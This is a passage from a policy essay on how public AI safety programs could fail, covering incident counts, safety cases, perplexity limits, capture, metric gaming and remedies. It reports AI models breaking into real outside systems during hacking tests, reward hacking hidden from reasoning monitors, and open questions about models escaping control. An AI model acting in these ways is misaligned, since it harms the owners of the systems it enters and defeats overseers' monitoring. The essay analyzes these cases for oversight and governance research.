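In a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

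### Incident counts

Incidents are more persuasive than test scores because something actually went wrong. But a low incident count can mean either that few incidents happened or that the search for them was poor, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows.

In July 2026 Anthropic said it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

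First search: 3 in 141,000, or 1 in 47,000

Wider search: 4 in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million

An agency that reported incidents per transcript could have claimed a 2,500-fold improvement in two months, although the models hadn't changed and the number of known incidents had gone up. The rate fell because many of the extra transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

An incident count without a rate is also a poor measure, because it rises when a company searches harder. A lab that looks carefully and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. If an agency's budget depended on lowering the count, the easiest way to lower it would be to stop looking for incidents.

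### Safety cases and METR's review

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's report works much like one. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that unknown misalignment of the most severe and pervasive kind is very unlikely. This format helps critics identify weak claims. But the company that writes the argument also wants to release the model. If a public agency counted the safety cases it accepted, the number would rise as companies learned which arguments the agency tends to accept.

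The final rating is also hard to compare from year to year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible." By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low," while saying that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low." The company deserves credit for publishing a worse rating, but nobody outside it can tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

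Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

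The reason for a "low" risk rating matters more than the rating itself. If the risk is low only because the models are too weak to get around their safeguards, the rating doesn't show whether the safeguards are any good. Anthropic and its competitors are trying to make their models stronger, so the report could rate the risk "low" every year until a model is strong enough to make that rating badly wrong.

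In its November review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that automates AI research. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but an agency that reported "no thresholds crossed" two years in a row might be referring to a different threshold each year.

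### Perplexity as a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested a much more precise measure, perplexity. Pachocki argued that labs should use it to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards.

Labs train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures only the first stage, by how surprised the model is at text it hasn't seen:

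perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability that the model gave to the correct next word)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. (In practice models predict pieces of words, and researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.)

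Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would agree on "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI by some concrete standard. As a first step, he published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.1 below its current model's loss in less than eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old pace.

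Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool." But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

Strong evidence supports the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore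 have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

If a lab can't improve its pretraining, it will try to get more out of reinforcement learning, where models learn to take shortcuts for reward. A limit meant to allow more time for safety work could then make models harder to trust.

A lab under a perplexity limit would want its model to look bad at prediction, the reverse of the usual incentive to look good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a lab builds a superb model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes under any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have a harder time with a lab that cut text into pieces in a new way or trained its model to predict several words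 at once, because either might be cheating or ordinary research.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs could keep discovering better training methods without using them while the limit held, then catch up very quickly once it rose or somebody broke it. They still favor the limit because it would slow development for a while, a flawed standard can improve, and perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. They want other limits alongside it because they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

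The two companies disagree less than it might seem. Pachocki had already warned that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across labs, and he wanted to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan has offered to work on shared measures. His objections to using perplexity as the only limit are convincing, but they don't rule out using it alongside other measures.

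Perplexity also measures how capable a model is, but the limits would rise only when people could oversee such models well enough. Adequate oversight is the safety condition, and nobody has proposed a number for it. With access to each lab's data and training methods, a public agency could probably learn to check the perplexity figures, but it still wouldn't know when to let the labs continue.

### What can be measured well

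Some parts of safety can be measured. A company can record whether an agent reached the open internet and how long it took to shut the agent down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside its offices, which would make them much harder to fake.

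A good measure often has an answer that the tester knows in advance. For example, before searching 481 million transcripts, a company could hide 100 invented incidents among them. If the search found 95 of those, a count of four real incidents would be believable, but if it found only 20, that count would mean very little. Real incidents may be subtler than invented ones, so the true detection rate is probably lower, but a rough estimate is still far better than none.

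It also helps to report figures in pairs, so that the easy way to improve one makes the other worse. A model can look safe by refusing every request that sounds dangerous, but it will also refuse many harmless ones. OpenAI reports on both and found that GPT-6 Astra had improved the balance without doing worse on either. Most of the weak measures above could be paired this way.

| Figure | Partner that would make it harder to game |
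|---|---|
| Papers and grants | Methods that a frontier lab now uses in training |
| Models tested | Days of access to each model, and requests that the lab refused |
| Score on a safety test | Score on a new version, written after training ended |
| Incidents found | Share of planted incidents that the same search found |
| Shortcuts mentioned in reasoning | Shortcuts taken without mention |
| Perplexity | Score on tasks after reinforcement learning |

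A public agency has an advantage with the third pair. It sells no models, so it can write tests in secret, use them once and replace them. A lab can do this too, but outsiders have to take its word that the people training the model never saw the questions.

Researchers are also trying to measure causes instead of symptoms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to calculate which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. An agency could use such a method to warn that a lab's training was rewarding deception before the model became good at it. The paper came out on December 3, 2026, so it is far too early to build a program around it. The method may also work poorly in the hardest cases, since researchers have to detect a trait before they can measure how common it is.

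The most reliable measures are of control, meaning how well people can contain, monitor and stop a model. They are worth funding, and an agency could report them honestly every year. They don't show whether a model would behave well if it were sure that nobody was checking. Cotra writes that researchers have no agreed way to find out whether more powerful systems would try to escape human control.

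## Which failures carry over to AI safety

Each of the six failures carries over to AI safety only if its cause is present there too. Which ones carry over also depends on whether the government is testing models, paying for alignment research or building advanced AI itself.

### Unready science

In 1971, planners could not have listed the remaining steps to a cure for cancer. Alignment researchers are in a similar position today, as Resolution's founders admit. Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules help explain what alignment research lacks and why some related problems look easier.

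| Task | Does the method contain the solution? | Can people agree on whether it works? | Is there a working core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning models that people can't fully check | Not yet | No | Partly |
| Finding and fixing security holes | Yes | Yes, for each hole | Yes |
| Containing AI agents | Mostly, for today's agents | Mostly | Yes |

Alignment does worst on testability, because good behavior in a test may not continue outside it.

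AI safety also fails the cause-effect rule for now. A vaccine works no matter who injects it, but a training method that works on this year's model may not work on next year's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) found that all but one of the methods it reviewed could fail because good behavior learned in training may not carry over to new situations. This problem may be less permanent than the one in teaching, because if researchers found a method that kept working, every lab could copy it exactly.

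Alignment has a technical core of sorts in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on 323 recorded events, counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. But two newer methods, in which an AI does the rating or a weaker model supervises a stronger one, share almost all of RLHF's weaknesses. So RLHF may be like cancer surgery in 1971, which was well worth improving but couldn't cure most cancers that had spread.

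Security testing meets the rules much more easily. An attack either succeeds or fails, and a repair fixes the vulnerability it used, although nobody can prove that no others remain. Security testing can still be expensive. *Expert Survey* (2025) counted a research area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. By that standard, experts rated securing AI supply chains and controlling access to models as important but not very tractable.

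The rules can be wrong. Hill recounts in *Three rules for technological fixes* that Sarewitz and Nelson used them to favor research on carbon capture over research on low-carbon energy, but solar power has since become cheap and carbon capture has not. A poor score is therefore a reason to expect slow progress but not to give up.

A testing body can do much of its job before anyone solves alignment. It can find out whether a model can break into a network, for example, but it can't certify that a very capable model is safe. A research funder will probably learn a lot but not produce a dependable method by the time labs need one. A state project would be in the worst position, because it would be building systems that nobody knows how to control.

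### Capture and misleading figures

The Virus Cancer Program went wrong because the people who received its money also helped judge its work. AI testing has a similar weakness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) says that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. It cites reports that developers have limited what evaluators can see and demanded results very quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices with "employee-like" privileges, but there are already tensions over what the evaluators can publish.

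Capture is likely at a testing body, though probably in a mild form. Staff could learn to avoid questions that annoy the companies that give them access, without anyone altering a result. A research funder depends less on the companies, but there are few alignment specialists, so the winners of one round of grants may judge the next. A state project would face the strongest pressure. Its main contractors would probably be the AI labs, and its data centers would bring jobs to districts whose representatives vote on its budget.

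Metric gaming arose because the missions had distant goals, yearly budgets, and no early way to check reported figures against the final result. AI safety programs share all three conditions. A model can also learn to do well on a measure without becoming any safer, a problem physicists don't have with a plasma, which behaves the same whatever figure they report.

A testing body is the most exposed of the three, since test results are its main product and people may release a dangerous model because it scored well. If a funder judges its success by counting papers, the main harm is wasted money. A state project could run better tests than either because it would control the training, but it would be evaluating its own work and would probably keep the results secret.

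### Drift, early building and lost funding

Programs drifted when their goal was hard and the same staff could work on something easier or more popular. AI safety staff could turn to cybersecurity, where progress is easier to demonstrate, or to national competitiveness, which politicians like. The American testing center has openly moved toward both. Testing bodies in general are likely to move further, because a cyberattack gets a minister's attention faster than a problem that may appear in a future model.

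A funder will drift from its mission more slowly, since its grant agreements tie researchers to a topic for a few years. A state project would very probably drift, because a powerful model is useful to an army whether or not it is aligned. The Manhattan Project changed its target from Germany to Japan without slowing down.

Premature scale-up requires a lot of money and something large to spend it on. Congress gave the Synthetic Fuels Corporation both, along with a production target. The American testing center is too small to make this mistake, and Britain's Alignment Project makes only small grants. A state project could easily make it. Training very large models would be partly justified, because researchers can't learn how they behave without training some. But a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival will be tempted to train the largest model it can afford instead of the smallest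 one that would answer the research question.

Funding for earlier missions collapsed when it depended on something outside the research, such as the price of oil. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that cooperation on AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while politics works on much shorter timescales. It gives the example of President Biden's reporting rule, which was revoked.

One good reason to expect steadier support this time is that AI systems will probably keep getting more capable and causing incidents that remind voters of the risk, whereas the gas lines of 1979 went away. Even so, a testing body remains vulnerable because few people would lose their jobs if it closed. A funder can protect the grants it has already awarded but not the next round. Cohen and Noll's reasoning implies that a state project would be the safest from cuts, even after it stopped being useful.

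### How AI safety differs from the older missions

**Private companies control the most advanced AI models.** *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the $1.5 billion the American government allocated to non-defense academic research on AI. Industry's lead makes a public program more likely to fail, because public researchers often can't study the best models and can't make anyone adopt their methods. That lead also makes premature scale-up less likely, since companies are already paying for the data centers.

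**The program examines its own suppliers.** AI testers have to ask the manufacturer for any model that isn't on sale yet. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a government agency crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, but that agency can buy cars like anyone else. Regulatory capture is therefore more likely in AI testing. The government has some power as a customer, because it could refuse to buy any model its testers hadn't seen. But it would have to be willing to go without the best models, which seems doubtful while it is racing a foreign rival.

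**AI now does part of the research**, an advantage no earlier mission had. This makes failure less likely in areas such as security, where people can easily check an answer. It helps less with alignment, because people would be relying on research by the kind of system they don't yet trust. The same tools also speed up the development of more powerful models. AI research assistants probably improve the odds of success a little, but they could also make them worse.

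**The deadline may be only years away.** A short deadline makes unready science much more dangerous. Operation Warp Speed delivered a vaccine within months, but it drew on about thirty years of research. Most work on aligning large models is far more recent.

Because AI safety has a short timeline, politicians who fund it now may still be in office to see the outcome, unlike the breeder reactor's backers. That gives them more reason to care about the outcome. A shorter program also has less time to drift. These benefits are small compared with losing the decades that cancer researchers had.

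With so little time, slowing AI development might help more than spending more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an economic model to compare ways of supporting safety research with computing power. If much safety progress happens without dedicated computing, slowing capability research gives that progress more time, while extra computing adds relatively little. In that case, governments that can negotiate a slowdown would be able to help more than those that can only write grants.

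### Leaving it to the labs or to donors

The best argument for leaving safety research to the labs is that they have the models, the computing and most of the people who understand both. Competition may also push some companies to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to competing firms, which build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier is in practice the frontier lab, where safety investment matters most, but it may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefit its safety work brings to everyone else.

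The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the related problem that many harms from AI fall on people other than the company and its customers. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that commercial labs may avoid studying or publicizing findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Labs do not always do this, since Google published its embarrassing result about Gemini's reasoning and Anthropic raised its own risk rating.

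Labs also change their safety commitments. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing over four years, but disbanded it ten months later, after its leaders left. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that labs themselves define safety, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. It notes that outside observers called Anthropic's revision of its main safety policy a significant weakening, and that the company made the revision without consulting government bodies or outside groups.

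Donors don't have to sell anything and can move quickly, but their funding can also end suddenly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety about $32 million in half a year. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. No government has withdrawn from AI safety as abruptly.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, worries that organizations defer too much to one dominant funder. Coefficient Giving, the funder behind Resolution, gives far more to AI safety than any other donor, and at least ten times as much as almost all of them. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This resembles capture, except that the funder's views take over. He wants several large funders instead, though he has an interest in the answer because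 he runs a donor advisory and a fund.

He also gives the main argument against his view. If any one of ten funders can pay for a harmful project, the project needs approval from only the most enthusiastic of them. He replies that a few large funders who share their assessments would be fairly safe from this. That seems right, and it applies to governments too, since a public fund is one more decision-maker with different blind spots.

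Unready science and misleading measures are risks for any AI safety program, whoever funds it. Labs are especially prone to goal drift, and philanthropic programs share the risk of funding collapse with public ones. The case for public money is strongest for exploratory research, because its benefits spread to everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls public grants essential for this research, but also suggests that governments could require AI companies to buy insurance and let the insurers fund research jointly.

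*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors private auditors for testing, so that it relies neither on companies "grading their own homework" nor entirely on the government's expertise. Private auditors could add a lot of capacity. But if the companies choose and pay them, they will have reason to be agreeable to keep their access, as government testers do, and also to keep their fees.

### Remedies and their record

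Outside technical reviewers have often been right about government technology missions and have often been ignored. The physicists who studied beam weapons for missile defense were right, but the government kept funding the weapons. Independent review offices also need to stay open, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, under a board with members from both parties and both chambers. The office produced about 750 publications, including a report that largely agreed with David Parnas about missile defense software. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, the year Congress eliminated its funding.

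The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* notes that critics called the office's reports biased and slow. Participants in a later workshop said the reports could take 18 months or more. The main argument for closing the office was that other agencies did the same work. The Democratic senator Jim Sasser had relayed the same criticism in 1979, so it did not come only from Republicans.

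The board may have helped the Office of Technology Assessment a little. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Casten (2019) say it created "a base of bipartisan support that nearly saved" the agency. But Peter Blair, a former assistant director there, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that early observers presumed such an agency wouldn't survive in a highly partisan environment, and that they were arguably right.

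The law that created the office is still in force, but the office has no money. The House bill to put the American AI testing center into law would likewise protect the center's legal existence but not its budget. Congress's auditor took over some of the office's work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. An AI testing body also can't take 18 months over a report, because the model it tested may be out of date before anyone reads it.

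Some states are making outside review depend less on developers' goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. California will certify evaluators but won't require any developer to use one. The Illinois law is the stronger remedy, though nobody will know for at least two years how well it works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access before a review begins, so that a developer can't withdraw access after a worrying discovery. It also recommends rotating evaluators before they grow too familiar with a company.

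Paying companies by milestone has worked well when both sides could tell whether a milestone had been reached. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay two companies in stages to develop spacecraft that would carry cargo to the space station. One of them, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private money, so NASA ended the agreement after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. The other, SpaceX, reached the station in 2012. AI safety programs could fund security research this way, but alignment research has few milestones as meaningful as a spacecraft reaching the station.

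Backing several approaches also has a good record, notably in Operation Warp Speed. It helps only if the approaches fail for different reasons, just as extra layers of missile defense add little if the same trick defeats them all. Funding RLHF and its two close relatives may therefore be little better than funding one of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* finds a more promising pair in debate, which Resolution is studying, and representation engineering, which works on the patterns inside a model. Together they would avoid almost all the failures it considered, if they are compatible. A public funder should care more about whether its projects fail for different reasons than about how many it has.

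Some striking evidence for a duty to publish comes from medicine. In 2000 the American government opened a public registry where researchers record a trial, including what it will measure, before the results are known. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

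Registration probably explains part of the change, because researchers could no longer pick the most favorable result afterward. Better routine care may also explain some of it, since it leaves less for a new drug to improve. A testing body could adopt registration cheaply by recording each test publicly in advance and publishing every result, with dangerous details removed.

Fixed terms for directors look much weaker. FBI directors have had ten-year terms since 1976, but presidents have fired two of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that presidents could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The director of a small center inside the Commerce Department would have an even weaker claim to protection. The Court sided with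 a Federal Reserve official the same day, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, but that ruling was narrow. Britain's Parliament could still pass a law protecting the leaders of its institute.

Multi-year budgets have a mixed record. ITER's treaty has kept the project funded but made it very hard to change. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation received its money in advance, and Congress later took much of it back. Britain's practice of planning several years of spending at once is a sensible compromise for alignment grants, which need more than a year but shouldn't be permanent.

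Stopping rules work best when someone outside the program applies them. In 2002 an independent board recommended ending a large American trial of hormone therapy about three years early because breast cancers had exceeded a limit set in advance, and the researchers stopped the trial. The Clinch River reactor project had no such board and continued for eight years after it had lost its purpose.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes something similar for AI labs. The labs would pay evaluators through a shared fund, so that no company paid its own, and an outside body could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The proposal is modeled on NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that astronauts' lives depend on. The proposal is good, but stopping a frontier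 training run would cost a company far more than ending a medical trial early, and its competitors might carry on, so a contract may not be enough to make the company comply.

### A ranking of the threats

Unready science is the biggest threat to the kind of program that exists now, a testing body with some research grants, because it is the most likely failure and none of the remedies above can remove it. Capture is the second biggest threat because the testers need permission from the companies and, increasingly, from the White House.

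Metric gaming ranks third. It is about as likely as capture, but a government can reduce it with secret tests and paired figures without needing anyone's permission. Goal drift ranks below it because a program that drifts toward security still does useful work, and outsiders can usually see the change. Funding collapse is a serious risk in the United States but less so in Britain, where support has lasted through changes of government. Premature scale-up ranks last because neither country is trying to build its own frontier model for safety reasons.

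The odds below are rough judgments of how likely each failure is to do serious damage by the end of 2030.

| Threat | Odds | What would show the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unready science | 75% | A publicly funded alignment method keeps working on two new generations of frontier models, and skeptical experts accept the evidence |
| Political capture | 50% | A testing body publicly advises against releasing a leading lab's model, and a year later still has its leaders, budget and access |
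| Metric gaming | 45% | For three years, published safety scores closely match both secret new tests and what auditors find in ordinary use |
| Goal drift | 40% | The share of public AI safety money spent on alignment is no lower in 2030 than in 2026 |
| Funding collapse | 30% | Both countries' testing bodies still have at least their 2026 budgets, after inflation, in 2030 |
| Premature scale-up | 5% | A government starts building a site to train its own frontier model before it has a tested way to control one |

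The order would be different for a state project that builds AI, with goal drift first and premature scale-up second, because either could make unready science disastrous rather than just disappointing. This forecast would look wrong if the project's technical board stopped a training run while a foreign rival was catching up and the government let the decision stand.
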